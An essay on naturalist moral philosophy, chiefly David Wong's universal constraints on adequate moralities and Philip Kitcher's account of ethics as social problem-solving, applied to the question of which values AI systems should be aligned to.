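# Does the function of morality limit which values an AI should be given?

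## The question and the ideas it rests on

Every society teaches its members what they owe one another, but societies disagree about what that is. Some naturalist philosophers, especially David Wong and Philip Kitcher, explain moral codes by their function, which is to let people who are partly selfish but need one another's help live together. On this view, several codes serve that function well enough, though some serve it too badly to be acceptable. The idea may bear on artificial intelligence because developers have to decide which values to give AI systems, and no set of values is accepted everywhere.

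People already ask AI assistants for advice on cases like this one. An eldest child is offered a job overseas, but their aging parents expect them to stay nearby. A family that puts duty to parents first would give one answer, a family that values personal independence would give another, and a sensible outsider could respect both.

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten personal dilemmas, including one about an eldest child abroad, to three leading assistants on behalf of users from ten countries. The advice favored the individual more than survey answers from the same countries did, by about three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. The gap was widest for Nigeria, while for Japan the advice favored the individual less than the survey answers did. These figures are rough because a single survey item represented local opinion on each dilemma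 and two other language models scored the advice. Still, an assistant that recommends one course of action has ranked family against independence, whether or not anyone at the company intended it to.

In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023), Wong recalls this disagreement from his childhood. He grew up Chinese American in the Midwest with a mother who could not understand the American obsession with happiness. She cared most about meeting one's responsibilities, above all to family. She thought contentment had some worth, but that one had to earn it. Wong partly agreed with her, but he also wanted to be free to pursue happiness. He finds the same conflict in the film *A Great Wall* (1986), in which a daughter in China picks up the idea of privacy from a visiting Chinese American relative and objects when her mother opens her mail. The mother is baffled that she should need permission to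 know what is going on in her daughter's life. Each side in such quarrels can accept that the other's values are important and disagree only about which values come first.

Slaveholders also had norms about who owed what to whom, but hardly anyone would now defend their code. In an 1859 speech that Wong quotes, a proslavery lawyer named O'Connor argued that Nature had assigned Black people to bondage. He said Nature had given them the strength to labour but denied them the intellect to govern or the will to work, and had supplied a master to coerce them, to the benefit of both. Wong counts this argument among the plainly false rationalisations of oppression. An assistant that advised people by the slaveholders' code would go wrong in a way that an assistant siding with the parents, or with the child, would not.

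Can the function of morality explain that difference? If so, we can distinguish acceptable moral codes from the rest without first assuming that one culture's code is correct.

### Moral codes and what they are for

A moral code is a system of norms, values and priorities by which a group or a person lives. Wong calls it "a morality", a guide that requires some actions and attitudes, forbids others and permits the rest. Most of it concerns how people treat one another, though it can also include a picture of a worthwhile life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* distinguishes a descriptive sense of "morality", the code that a group or individual in fact puts forward, from a normative sense, the code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. This report uses "moral code" in the descriptive sense, which implies no approval, so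 slaveholders had a moral code too.

The function of morality is the job that moral codes do, or the problem they solve. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Wong describes morality as a part of culture that promotes and regulates cooperation between people without depending on force. He says it also brings some order to conflicting motives within each person, such as selfish and generous ones. Kitcher starts from the related idea that ethics is a human invention for solving social problems.

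Wong compares moral codes to bridges. Bridges exist only because people need to cross rivers and ravines, but people can't design a good one however they like, because the crossing and the available materials limit what will hold. The materials for a moral code are human beings, whose mixture of concern for themselves and concern for others Wong takes to be largely innate.

A thing can have a function and fail at it, as a failing heart does. A moral code can therefore be given a functional test, which is whether it does its job well enough for the beings who live by it. A code that passes is adequate. A universal constraint is a feature that every adequate code must have, given the function of morality and human nature. Wong's standard example is a norm of returning good for good.

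Naturalism here is mainly a method. In *Naturalizing Ethics*, Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong (2016) refuse to base any norm on a god's command and deny that philosophers can reach substantive moral truths by analysing concepts alone. A naturalist may accept the Golden Rule, but not because it is in scripture. Naturalists must test claims about what morality is and what people need against evidence from psychology, anthropology and biology. Many philosophers use the label more narrowly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), it usually means the view that moral facts are natural facts that hold independently of anyone's beliefs or attitudes. Relativists reject that view, though most of them, including Wong, are naturalists in the broader sense.

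### Relativism, with and without limits

People use "relativism" to mean at least three things, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes. The first is the empirical observation that societies disagree deeply about morals. The second is a metaethical thesis about whether moral judgments are true or justified for everyone. The third is a normative thesis about how to treat people with whom one disagrees, usually that one should tolerate them. The functional argument concerns the metaethical thesis, which a person can accept without drawing any conclusion about tolerance.

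Wong, adapting a definition from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, defines metaethical relativism as the view that "there is no single true or most justified morality". The words "or most justified" cover the view that a moral code, like an order or a warning, cannot be true or false but can have better or worse reasons behind it. Universalism is the opposite view, that there is a single true or most justified morality. Wong avoids the older name "absolutism" because philosophers also use it for the belief in rules without exceptions, such as "Never lie", and a universalist can think that some lies are right.

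Because the definition only denies something, it leaves room for very different positions. One extreme is what Wong calls "anything goes", the view that the standards a group or even a single person has established determine which morality is true or justified. On this view, O'Connor's code would have been true for the slaveholders. Wong's own position, pluralistic relativism, is that more than one morality is true but not every morality is. He also speaks of a "bounded plurality" of true moralities, and he does not think a society's acceptance of a code shows that the code is one of them.

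Others also hold this middle position, and some of them started from universalism. The philosopher Philippa Foot held, somewhat tentatively, that common features of human nature limit what a good life could be. She thought it was objectively true that the Nazi attempt to exterminate the Jews was wrong, but she allowed that reason may be unable to settle every moral disagreement.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

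The claim that moral codes have a function does not by itself imply that any particular code is wrong. Someone could accept it and also hold that any code that lasted for centuries, including the slaveholders' code, must have served that function.

*The function excludes some codes.* This is a stronger claim, because it requires a job that a code can fail at and a standard for failure. Flanagan and colleagues base it on the idea that creatures' ends limit what is good for them. Not every kind of food or shelter suits human beings, and neither does every way of living together. A universalist can agree with this and hold that the function excludes every code but one. David Copp, another philosopher on the middle ground, moves partway toward that view. He argues that all societies have the same basic needs, such as maintaining their population and system of cooperation across generations, so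 the codes they have reason to choose will be much alike.

*More than one code remains.* The defender of "anything goes" agrees with Wong on this, but for a reason Wong rejects, which is that no code was ever excluded. Wong's reason is that morality's function and human nature together leave open how people should rank values that they share. According to a review of his earlier book, *Natural Moralities* (2006), in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his case centres on the claims that facts about human beings greatly limit what could do morality's job and that they also leave a good deal undecided. A group settles the rest by its own value priorities, which Wong calls local criteria.

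If Wong is right on all three counts, the functional test rules out O'Connor's code but gives no basis for choosing between the parents and the eldest child.

### Targets, bounds and lists

A value target is whatever an AI system's designers want its values to match. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences the person's behaviour reveals, the preferences the person would have if rational and informed, the person's interests, and values. He uses "values" to mean what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. In the case of the job overseas, an assistant that follows instructions answers the question as the child put it. One that serves the child's interests works out which choice would make the child's life go better.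 One that follows values needs a moral code before it can answer, so somebody has to decide whose code it uses.

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want or as they should. It need not aim at a single moral code. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), alignment research has concentrated on a small set of normative targets, while recent work on "pluralistic alignment" lets different stakeholders set their own.

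A bound excludes some value targets without choosing among the rest. Gabriel, for example, calls the requirement that AI not act against human interests a "rough boundary condition" for acceptable development and use. This requirement does not tell a designer how to weigh one person's claims against another's. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) picture the difference as a landscape. Rules and safety training push a system away from the bad regions and leave it in a wide middle zone where its behaviour is merely "not-unsafe". They argue that the system needs something to move toward if its behaviour is to do people good. A bound that excluded the slaveholders' code would be worth having, but it would not give the eldest child an answer.

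One popular way to find a target is to draw up a catalogue of norms or values that all human societies share, or are claimed to share. Several studies of moral universals offer such lists. Their appeal is political as well as philosophical. Gabriel warns that designing AI around one moral doctrine imposes it on people who reject it, and that with powerful technology this could become a form of domination. A list that everyone already accepts seems to avoid this problem, which is partly why he is drawn to human rights, for which theorists have found justifications in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), a survey, similarly argues that because values differ and often conflict across nations and cultures, designers should look for a "foundational moral consensus" as a baseline. Another term for this shared morality is "common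 core morality", used in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) proposes five specific values: survival, sustainable intergenerational existence, society, education and truth. It argues both that human existence requires these values and that traditions around the world support them. The functional argument relies on the first of these reasons, whereas a catalogue strictly needs only the second.

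### The argument in full

The whole argument runs as follows.

1. Moral codes have a function: they make cooperation possible among partly selfish beings and, Wong adds, bring some order to each person's motives.
2. Given human nature, a code must have certain features to do this job well enough, and some codes lack them. Those codes fail the functional test.
3. If a code fails the test, that is a good reason to reject it as a guide to how people should live.
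4. More than one code passes, and the function of morality does not single out one of the adequate codes as the best.
5. The codes that fail include the oppressive ones, such as the slaveholders', that almost everyone would reject.
6. The values that people give to an AI system should therefore fall within the set of adequate codes, and local criteria can settle what the set leaves open.
7. A catalogue of universal norms is a poorer guide than this set, because it records what societies have in common, whether or not the common norms do morality's job, and omits the priorities on which adequate codes differ.

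The conclusion is that the function of morality should limit which values an AI is given, and that the set of adequate moral codes is a better target for those values than a single list of universal norms.

Premises 1 to 5 belong to the philosophical dispute, in which Wong is the main advocate. Premises 6 and 7 are inferences from his work. He writes about how humans should live with their disagreements, and he applies his view to female genital cutting and abortion, not to the design of machines.

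Without premise 3, the functional test could still sort moral codes, but nobody would have a reason to live by one code or give up another. If premise 4 were false because only one code passed the test, the argument would lead to universalism, and AI developers would have a single code to aim for. Premise 5 determines whether the test rules out enough codes to be useful. If the slaveholders' code could pass, the test would permit an AI to advise people by that code.

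## Wong's constraints on any adequate morality

Wong argues that a moral code needs four features to do morality's job. It must have a norm of returning good for good, justify its hierarchies without falsehoods, make room for people who disagree, and support the personal relationships in which children grow into capable adults. He derives these constraints from morality's function and facts about human beings, so each is only as secure as the claims about both that support it.

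### Two functions and the materials at hand

Wong holds that morality has two functions: to promote cooperation between people without force, and to bring some order to conflicting motives within each person. The first excludes the cooperation a garrison gets from a conquered town by threatening to shoot anyone who stops working. The second helps a woman who wants both to keep her savings and to pay her brother's rent. If her moral code includes a rough idea of what a sister owes a brother, she does not have to decide from scratch every month.

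Wong has described this inner function in more than one way. Christopher Gowans, reviewing *Natural Moralities* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports it as individual flourishing. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong describes it more narrowly as "internal motivational coherence". A code that trained people to be contented servants might make their motives very coherent, though few of us would say they flourished. The broader description lets the functional test exclude more codes, but it is easier to dispute because moral codes differ on what flourishing is.

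Wong's comparison of moral codes with bridges allows for more than one good code, since several bridge designs may hold. In *What Is the Nature of Morality?*, Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong think ethics can proceed as engineering does, relying largely on inference from experience rather than on self-evident first principles. They note that engineers work this way and nobody concludes that all bridges are equally good.

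The materials of morality are people, who have physical and social needs, a need for knowledge, and motives that range from selfish to generous. One of Wong's comments on Confucian ethics shows how these materials can limit a morality's design. The early Confucians Mencius and Xunzi taught that ministers should tell their superiors frankly what they thought was right, but did not say that ministers should be protected from a superior's anger. Wong agrees that frankness is valuable, but he told Marshall that this was "simply expecting too much" of ministers. He objects that the norm depends on more courage than most officials have. He would have contemporary Confucians add a right to free expression, because protected criticism helps the whole society by keeping power in check.

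Unlike an engineer's steel, people's motives change with the morality they learn. Wong (2007), in *Constructing Normative Objectivity in Ethics*, argues that learning moral reasons helps to shape both self-interested and other-interested motives so that people cooperate more readily. Moral education therefore produces some of the motives that a moral code relies on. Anyone who objects that a code expects too much of people has to specify which people they mean and how those people were raised.

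### Reciprocity

A farmer who helps a neighbour bring in the harvest loses a day's work on her own fields. She may care about the neighbour, but Wong takes self-interest to be a deep and persistent part of human psychology, so her concern will not always outweigh the loss. A norm that people should return good for good lets her count on help in return, which leaves her with less to lose. Because morality is supposed to work without force, a moral code cannot compel her to help when she cares too little to do so. It therefore needs some norm of this kind, which Wong says "helps relieve the strains on motivation" that cooperation creates.

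Suppose a village's code praises people for helping at harvest but does not require those who receive help to give anything in return. Households that take help and never give it would finish early every year and keep their good name. The generous households would do extra work each time, and eventually some would stop helping. The villagers would then need either more generosity than most people have or somebody to force them to help. A very demanding code could fail in the same way if it required everyone to give without limit and forbade them to expect anything back.

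The constraint is loose, since Wong requires only some fitting return. Codes can differ over what counts as fitting, how soon it is due and what a person owes for a gift they never asked for. Flanagan and colleagues list norms of reciprocity among the moral beliefs likely to turn up in various cultures, along with beliefs about killing and property. We would expect this if Wong is right, but it supports him less strongly than his argument about motives does, because cultures might share a norm they could have done without.

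### Whether people can outgrow self-interest

Gowans challenges the factual premise of the reciprocity argument. In Mahayana Buddhism, the ideal person is the Bodhisattva, who seeks enlightenment for the sake of all beings. Mahayana Buddhists hold that everyone has an innate capacity to become one through the Six Perfections: generosity, morality, patience, effort, meditation and insight. They think meditation reveals that we are so deeply connected that we are not really distinct selves. They accept that people are self-interested but attribute this to a limited understanding that training can overcome. On this view, Wong is wrong to treat self-interest as part of human nature, because it belongs to an early stage of human development.

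A defender of Wong can start from Gowans's own concession that some Buddhist moralities include forms of reciprocity. A community can honour the Bodhisattva as an ideal and still need norms for the many members who are far from reaching it. The villagers who resent their neighbours' idleness would not stop resenting it as soon as they took up meditation. This seems to me a good defence of the constraint for any society that has existed so far, but it makes the constraint conditional. Every adequate code needs reciprocity as long as most of the people living by it remain fairly self-interested.

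Gowans reports that Wong makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Thomas Nagel in a discussion of distributive justice. Wong accuses Nagel of giving too much weight to acquisitive motives, and suggests that Nagel's view reflects a bias of American culture and distorts the possibilities of human nature. A Buddhist could say much the same about Wong's own view of self-interest. The principle that morality cannot require behaviour that, as Flanagan and colleagues put it, "no human beings have a propensity to seek" does not help Wong, because some people plainly do seek to live selflessly. The argument for reciprocity needs the stronger claim that a society cannot count on most of its members to do so.

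Gowans also asks what evidence Wong would accept. Wong wants to avoid scientism, the belief that only the empirical sciences can tell us what humans are like, and he allows that there may be legitimate approaches other than naturalism. But if the insights of trained meditators count as evidence, Buddhists can use them to dispute his constraints. Psychologists may never settle whether selves are distinct, but they can study whether long training makes people less self-interested, and how many people it affects. *Moral relativism and Chinese philosophy* (Huang and Xiao, 2014), a volume of essays on Wong's work, includes a chapter that raises a separate problem for the reciprocity constraint, along with Wong's responses to his critics.

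### Justifiability to the governed

Most moral codes put some people's interests below other people's. Wong's second constraint is that the justification for doing so must not depend on falsehoods, such as the natural inferiority of a race or the natural incapacities of women. He argues that morality evolved culturally as a distinctive, largely voluntary way of getting people to cooperate. People accept an arrangement voluntarily only if nobody has coerced or deceived them into it. Someone who accepts a low position because of a lie about her own nature has been deceived, so her cooperation is not voluntary. This argument draws on the history of morality as well as on human psychology, and a critic may doubt that the constraint follows from the function of cooperation alone.

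O'Connor's speech in defence of slavery fails this test because, without its falsehoods about Black people, he had no justification to offer the people he wanted to keep enslaved. Wong cites Paul Millett's remark that the speech is a thoroughly Aristotelian defence of slavery, applied to races. Aristotle thought some people were natural slaves, suited to be the possessions and instruments of others. He compared the master's rule to the soul's rule over the body, and held that men naturally rule over women. Any moral code that relies on these claims fails for the same reason as O'Connor's speech.

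The constraint permits some kinds of authority. A father who makes his four-year-old take medicine overrides the child's wishes, but he can justify this with the true claim that the child does not understand the illness.

Religious codes are harder to judge. The critics in Huang and Xiao ask whether Wong should count non-naturalistic moralities as adequate. In many cases he apparently could, since a community that returns good for good because it believes a god commands it may cooperate as well as one that accepts Wong's account. But if a code gives priests power over everyone else on the ground that a god chose them, the constraint applies only if that claim is false, and believers and naturalists will disagree about that. This inference from the constraint's wording suggests that people cannot always apply the functional test without first settling other disputes.

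### Accommodation

People who share the same values still disagree about what those values mean and which matters most. Wong thinks such disagreement is everywhere, including within a single tradition, and that some of it would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. If people cooperated only with those who agreed with them, cooperation would come under what he calls "impossible pressure". An adequate code must therefore value accommodation, a willingness to maintain constructive relationships with people one seriously disagrees with. Sullivan (2016), in *Moral Relativism and Chinese Philosophy*, adds that these relationships must be noncoercive.

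At a minimum, this means people with rival moral views should try to live together in peace. Wong also recommends learning from the other side, compromising with it and settling disputes in ways that preserve the relationship, though he accepts that this is not always possible.

A sect might require its members to cut off anyone who ranks their shared values differently. Every quarrel over priorities would then split the group, and each time it would lose the labour and skills of the people who left. Such a sect might still last for generations if it were small and had more tolerant neighbours. The argument shows that people need some accommodation, especially in a large and varied society, but not how much.

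Wong is more cautious in his work with Flanagan and colleagues. They say that tolerance, accommodation and forgiveness can be moral ends of many traditions, but they call these "contingent matters". This is hard to reconcile with Wong's claim that every adequate morality must include accommodation, unless they are describing existing traditions, some of which would then be inadequate.

### The relationships that form capable people

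A moral code is of little use to people who cannot plan or act on their decisions. In *Natural Moralities*, Wong calls these abilities "effective agency". Effective agents can set reasonably clear priorities among their ends and have a reasonable chance of achieving them. According to Gowans, Wong holds that this requires an "effective identity": enough self-esteem, an ability to balance the different sides of oneself, and a capacity to work out what social norms imply in practice. Nobody develops these qualities alone, because other people shape our characters deeply, above all those who care for us early in life. So an adequate code must support personal relationships, such as those in a family, and allow people special duties to those close to them.

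A code of complete impartiality would fail on this account. If parents could give their own child no more attention than any other child in the city, no child would have an adult who reliably knew and cared for them. Children might then grow up without the abilities that any code, including an impartial one, requires of its members. The argument shows that each child needs an adult who stays to care for them, but it does not show that the adult must be a biological parent or that a family must take any particular form.

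Wong uses this constraint against liberal philosophers such as John Rawls, who he thinks cannot account for the importance of community and family. Liberals want people to direct their own lives, but people learn to do so in relationships that liberal theories tend to neglect. The argument also seems to limit how far a code can put the family first. If effective agents set their own priorities, a code under which elders decided everything for their adult children would deprive the children of the practice they need. Wong thinks that, at least in the dominant moral traditions of the United States, justice within the family calls for attention to individual rights as well as the common good.

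### How a moral statement can be true

Many codes could meet all four constraints, so Wong needs something else to determine what is right in a particular society. In *Natural Moralities*, he holds that the norms a group accepts "establish the truth conditions for moral statements as made by its members", as long as those norms meet the universal constraints. The truth conditions of a statement are the circumstances in which it would be true. If a group member says that breaking a promise to a cousin is wrong, the statement is true when the group's norms forbid breaking such a promise and meet the constraints. Slaveholders' norms permitted slavery but violated a constraint, so when slaveholders said that slavery was right, the statement was not true even for them.

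The group supplies the local criteria, which are its own priorities among values. Wong thought that groups should set most of these priorities, because cooperation would break down if everyone set their own.

Flanagan and colleagues compare a Confucian community, which ranks social harmony very high, with a community that puts individual rights and autonomy first. Both codes can meet the needs of the people who live by them, partly because each rules the other out. A code that endorsed both rankings would give no guidance, because "when everything is acceptable, nothing is action-guiding". So a norm can be wrong for one community even though it is part of another community's adequate code.

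This goes further than saying that different circumstances call for different rules. Oxygen is poisonous to anaerobic bacteria and vital to us, but that difference is not a disagreement. Flanagan and colleagues accept that some moral differences are like this, and that a community's surroundings help explain why it came to put harmony first. But they think this priority is correct for the community because it belongs to a whole system of norms that fulfills morality's function, not because of the surroundings. Universalists reply that one general principle, applied in different circumstances, could explain the same variety.

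The constraints do not depend on this account of truth. Gowans points out that a noncognitivist, who denies that moral judgments can be true or false, might still accept limits on what counts as an adequate morality. Someone who doubts that it makes sense to call more than one morality true could still agree that the slaveholders' code is inadequate and that several other moralities are adequate.

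### The daughter's mail

In *A Great Wall*, a daughter objects to her mother opening her letters. Their quarrel shows how the constraints and local criteria fit together. Wong treats it as a conflict between the values of relationship and community and those of autonomy and individual rights. He told Marshall that his general method is to establish the nonmoral facts, remove the bias that comes from people's interests, and then apply the universal constraints. The following application of that method to the letters is an inference from his theory.

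The mother and daughter might still disagree even if they agreed on every relevant fact, including what the letters say and how the daughter feels about it, and each admitted to an interest in the outcome. The mother likes to know what is going on, and the daughter likes to be left alone.

Reciprocity does not rule out either the mother's code or the daughter's, because both can require parents and children to return each other's care. Whether the mother's code is justifiable to the governed depends on the reason she gives for it. Her justification fails if she says that girls are naturally incapable of managing their own affairs, because that is false. But if she says that people in a family share one another's lives, she is stating a priority, which no fact refutes.

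The requirement to promote effective agency supports both the mother and the daughter. The daughter became a capable person partly through her mother's close attention, but she also needs some practice at running her own life. Having her letters opened probably doesn't deprive her of that practice by itself, though the case would be different if her mother also chose her friends, job and husband without asking her. The requirement of accommodation applies to how they handle their disagreement. A moral code would fail this requirement if it made the mother throw her daughter out for objecting, or made the daughter break with her mother over the opened letters.

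Wong's constraints therefore leave two adequate codes. "You wronged me by opening my letter" may be false under the one that puts relationship first and true under the one that puts autonomy first. Each code can still give some weight to the other's main value. Wong says that an ethic of relationship can protect individuals while trying to reconcile their interests with those of others, and that an ethic of rights needs enough community for people to care about one another's rights. The mother might agree to ask before opening letters, and the daughter might agree to tell her the news.

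It is less clear which code applies to the daughter's own statement. She grew up in a Chinese family in China but learned about privacy from a visitor.

### People with more than one group

Gowans raises this difficulty with a few Confucian families in the largely individualistic United States. They think American society should set different priorities in some important respects, and both sets of priorities satisfy the universal constraints. If the norms accepted in a group determine what is true for its members, the families seem to be mistaken simply because they are outnumbered. Gowans objects that this gives them little reason to commit to the majority's values. The need to cooperate may give them a reason to go along, but it does not show that their values are wrong.

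As a possible repair, he considers requiring the group to choose its norms by a fair procedure in which everyone has a say. The families would then at least have been heard. But people do not usually hold their values because a procedure produced them. A Confucian son who cares for his father would not think that losing a vote had cancelled his duty to do so.

Gowans expects Wong to answer that the families also belong to the Confucian tradition, in which their values are correct. But they would then belong to two groups with conflicting norms, as many people do. If each person's mix of groups determined what was true for that person, moral truth would vary from one individual to the next. Gowans assumes that Wong wants to avoid this subjectivism. He also asks how a group's norms must come about to determine what is true, since norms that people accept only under coercion or oppression surely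 should not count.

In his later interview with Marshall, Wong rejects the idea that causes the problem, that people are bound by a group's norms because they belong to it. He thinks groups matter because we learn morality and moral language from other people, so people who share a tradition tend to share values and priorities. But many of us learn from several traditions and interpret them in our own way, so our moral concepts may reflect that mixture. On this view, the Confucian families are not wrong just because they are a minority, and the daughter can make her complaint sincerely and correctly even if most people around her would side with her mother.

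This answers the objection about minorities, but it brings Wong closer to the position that Gowans thought he would want to avoid. If the daughter's concepts are partly her own, the local criteria that apply to her may also be partly her own. This still differs from the view that anything a person believes is true for them, because the universal constraints apply to her whatever she has learned, and because she did not invent her concepts, so they overlap a good deal with her mother's. But it weakens the earlier argument that groups must set priorities because chaos would follow if individuals each set their own. If people in the same household can have different priorities without either being wrong, they will have to rely more on accommodation to live together. Wong gives this mixture of influences as a reason why every adequate morality must include accommodation.

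## Kitcher's account of ethics as a way of solving social problems

Philip Kitcher asks what problems people had before they had moral codes and how they solved them, whereas Wong works out what any adequate moral code must contain. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Kitcher argues that our distant ancestors invented ethics to make living together easier, and that people have been revising it ever since. He calls this view pragmatic naturalism. On his account, we judge a moral code mainly by comparing it with the code it replaced and asking which problems the change solved and which it caused.

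### Altruism and its failures

In *Précis of The Ethical Project*, Kitcher (2012) defines a psychological altruist as an animal that changes its wishes, emotions and intentions in response to those it perceives in others. Suppose a girl alone in a kitchen wants to eat a whole loaf. When her hungry brother walks in, she wants him to have half. She is an altruist if she wants this because she sees he is hungry. If she gives him half only so that he will share his own loaf tomorrow, she is not, because she is still pursuing the wish she had when she was alone.

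In *Afterthoughts*, a reply to his critics, Kitcher (2012) distinguishes three dimensions along which altruism varies. Intensity is how much weight a person gives to another's desires, range is which individuals the person responds to at all, and scope is the contexts in which the person responds to them. The girl might care about her brother's hunger as much as her own, ignore the children next door, and share bread with him but never her toys. In *Kitcher's Revolutionary Reasoning Inversion in Ethics*, the philosopher Christine Clavien lists two more dimensions from Kitcher's book, which are discernment about how an action will affect others and empathetic skill. Kitcher does not say in advance which combination ethics should produce, and he does not define altruism as giving everyone's desires equal weight.

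Kitcher thinks our ancestors once lived as chimpanzees and bonobos do, in groups of mixed age and sex. Animals can live this way only if they respond to one another to some extent. He suggests that altruism toward offspring spread to other kin and then to unrelated animals, because weak animals survived better if they formed alliances. But this altruism was limited. An animal would ignore a companion from a rival alliance, or any companion when the reward was tempting enough. Kitcher calls it an altruism failure when one member of a group does not adjust to what another plainly wants or feels. These failures led to conflict, and making peace took a long time. In a passage that Smith quotes in *Function and Truth in Ethics*, Kitcher says chimpanzees can spend up to six hours a day huddled together when a group is very tense. He offers parts of this prehistory only as a way things could have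 happened, and critics dispute some of it.

Human beings found an easier method, which Kitcher calls normative guidance. It is the ability to control one's own behaviour by following a command or rule. In the simplest case, someone who would have ignored another person's wishes obeys an order to take them into account. The first commands were probably of the form "Don't do that!", and people obeyed because they feared the consequences. Later groups drew on other emotions too, such as awe of ancestors and gods, pride in belonging, and the comfort of being on good terms with neighbours. Kitcher thinks a conscience is a mixture of all these, and he denies that a purer moral motive lies behind them. The mixture is useful because a person with several reasons to keep a rule may still keep it when one of those reasons no longer motivates them.

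The earliest rules probably required people to share what was scarce and not to start fights. Kitcher pictures the members of a small band working them out together around a fire, roughly as equals. He thinks people made their rules this way for perhaps four-fifths of the history of ethics.

### How one function leads to others

Kitcher defines functions in relation to problem backgrounds, the conditions that make a difficulty recur. Those who face the difficulty may understand it fully, sense it vaguely or, like a plant in dry soil, be unaware of it. The people around the fire knew only that they kept quarrelling and could not have named limited altruism as their problem. Ethics could therefore have the function of remedying altruism failures even though nobody designed it to do so.

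Kitcher argues that the social problems ethics addresses have an objective side as well as a subjective one. If they depended only on what people happened to want, a group could give its moral code any function it liked. The quarrels frustrated the people who lived through them, and would have frustrated almost anyone else in the same conditions, though Kitcher allows that a few unusual people might not mind. A hunter, a toolmaker and a mother with a sick child want different things, but they all need some help and some peace. Kitcher compares the quarrels to the symptoms of a parasitic infection, which return until someone treats the cause.

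Kitcher calls remedying altruism failures the original function of ethics. He compares the later development of ethics to the history of transport. People first wanted to reach new places, and to reach familiar ones faster and more easily. Motor vehicles, ships and aircraft let them do so, but then people had to build roads and landing strips and prevent collisions. That required signals, driving lessons, inspections, police and insurance, each with a function that no one could have had in mind before there were vehicles. Transport has improved, but engineers were never approaching a perfect transport system. In the abstract of a 2011 talk in *Pragmatic Naturalism*, Kitcher describes ethical progress in the same way, as "progress from, rather than progress toward".

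A rule that everyone must share food implies that it is good for everyone to have enough. People who accept this have a reason to produce more food and store some for hard times, so they begin to divide the work. Some jobs take long training, and the elders look for young people who are suited to them. They start to praise industry, obedience and courage, at first in the few who do difficult work and eventually in everybody. A band that wants to trade with the people across the river must also extend some of its protections to strangers. After many generations, people want more from life than food and safety, such as to develop their talents and contribute something to their society. Kitcher concludes that ethics has acquired a derived function, to enlarge the range of lives open to human beings. He admits that this history, too, is only a possible one.

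The derived function can interfere with the original one. Kitcher calls this a functional conflict, in which serving one function better means serving another worse. Suppose a village has a little spare grain after the harvest. The villagers can divide it equally, so that nobody goes hungry in a bad winter, or they can use it to feed two gifted apprentices while they learn to work metal. Kitcher thinks that the first ethical rules kept the members of a band equal, but that as new kinds of life became possible, attention moved from the wishes of all to the flourishing of the talented, and large inequalities followed.

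### Progress before truth

For Kitcher, ethical progress means fulfilling the functions of ethics, both original and derived, more thoroughly and more efficiently. This standard is easy to apply when the functions do not conflict. For example, a village that stops losing half its stored grain to rats can feed both the hungry and the apprentices. In such cases Kitcher is even willing to speak of ethical experts, since anyone who knows the relevant facts can say what would help.

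Functional conflicts are harder, and Kitcher considers and rejects two simple rules for them. The strict rule counts a change as progress only if no function suffers, so taking the grain from the apprentices to save a starving family would not be progress, because it would set back the apprentices' training. The permissive rule counts a change as progress whenever it serves some function better, however much the others suffer, so it would be progress to take the grain from the family for the apprentices, and progress again to give it back.

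Kitcher wants people to compare whole packages of gains and losses in light of the problems that gave rise to each function. He does not offer a formula for the comparison. He thinks an individual, however wise, can only propose how much weight each function should have, and the community has to decide. His definition of progress is therefore incomplete until people take a moral position about priorities. On his account, the function of morality does not settle functional conflicts by itself, and these are often the cases in which people most want guidance.

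Kitcher proposes giving the original function more weight again and applying it to the whole human population instead of a small band. He thinks everyone should have a serious and equal opportunity to live a worthwhile life, which includes choosing their own projects, having some success in them, and enjoying lasting relationships. He tries to combine the original and derived functions by saying that the richer kinds of life ethics has made possible should be open to everyone. He argues that anyone who wants to favour a privileged few must explain how to tell them from the people whose wishes do not count, and how the two groups would go on making rules together. He thinks it would be very hard to explain this coherently.

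Kitcher defines moral truth in terms of moral progress, whereas most philosophers who believe in moral progress think it consists in replacing false moral beliefs with true ones. Every rule corresponds to a statement, as "Don't lie" corresponds to "Lying is wrong". The statement is true if people adopted the rule in a progressive change and would keep it through an indefinite series of further progressive changes. Kitcher borrows the pragmatist William James's phrase in saying that truth "happens to an idea". On this definition, people can know that a change was progress without knowing whether the corresponding statement is true, since that depends on whether the rule would survive all later progress.

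### John Woolman's bill of sale

Kitcher's main evidence that progress comes before truth is the life of John Woolman, an eighteenth-century American Quaker. When Woolman was a young man, his employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. He did, but wrote in his journal that he felt "afflicted in his mind". Over the following weeks and months he thought about it, talked with other Quakers and argued with defenders of slavery, and he spent most of his adult life campaigning against it.

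Kitcher asks what Woolman could have discovered. The physicist Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays because he saw a screen glow, and we can explain how the rays made it glow. Nothing comparable happened to Woolman. Thousands of his contemporaries did the same kind of thing every day without being troubled. His journal contains no graphic accounts of cruelty to slaves, and no individual slave appears in it as a full character. It is mostly arguments about what a Christian ought to do.

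Woolman could not tell from his uneasiness alone that the sale was wrong, because he knew that respectable people around him felt none, and nothing about the feeling showed that his own reaction was the correct one. Nor, as far as anyone knows, did he reach his conclusion by a philosophical test such as Kant's, which asks whether everyone could act on the same principle. A loose version of that test would not have helped, because the dispute was about whether slaves were a legitimate exception. Even with a precise version, he would have had good reason to wonder whether he had made a mistake when nearly everybody disagreed with him.

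The case is good evidence against sudden moral insight but weaker evidence against moral discovery in general, since scientists also distrust their first results and argue about them for years. William Rottschaefer, a philosopher who believes in moral facts, suggests that empathy may let people detect them. Kitcher answers that children learn from their community which acts to call wrong, and would learn this just as well if the community were not tracking any moral facts. He thinks someone who believes in such facts must explain how people first detected them, as we can explain how an instrument detects radiation. Woolman's journal neither provides that explanation nor shows that none is possible.

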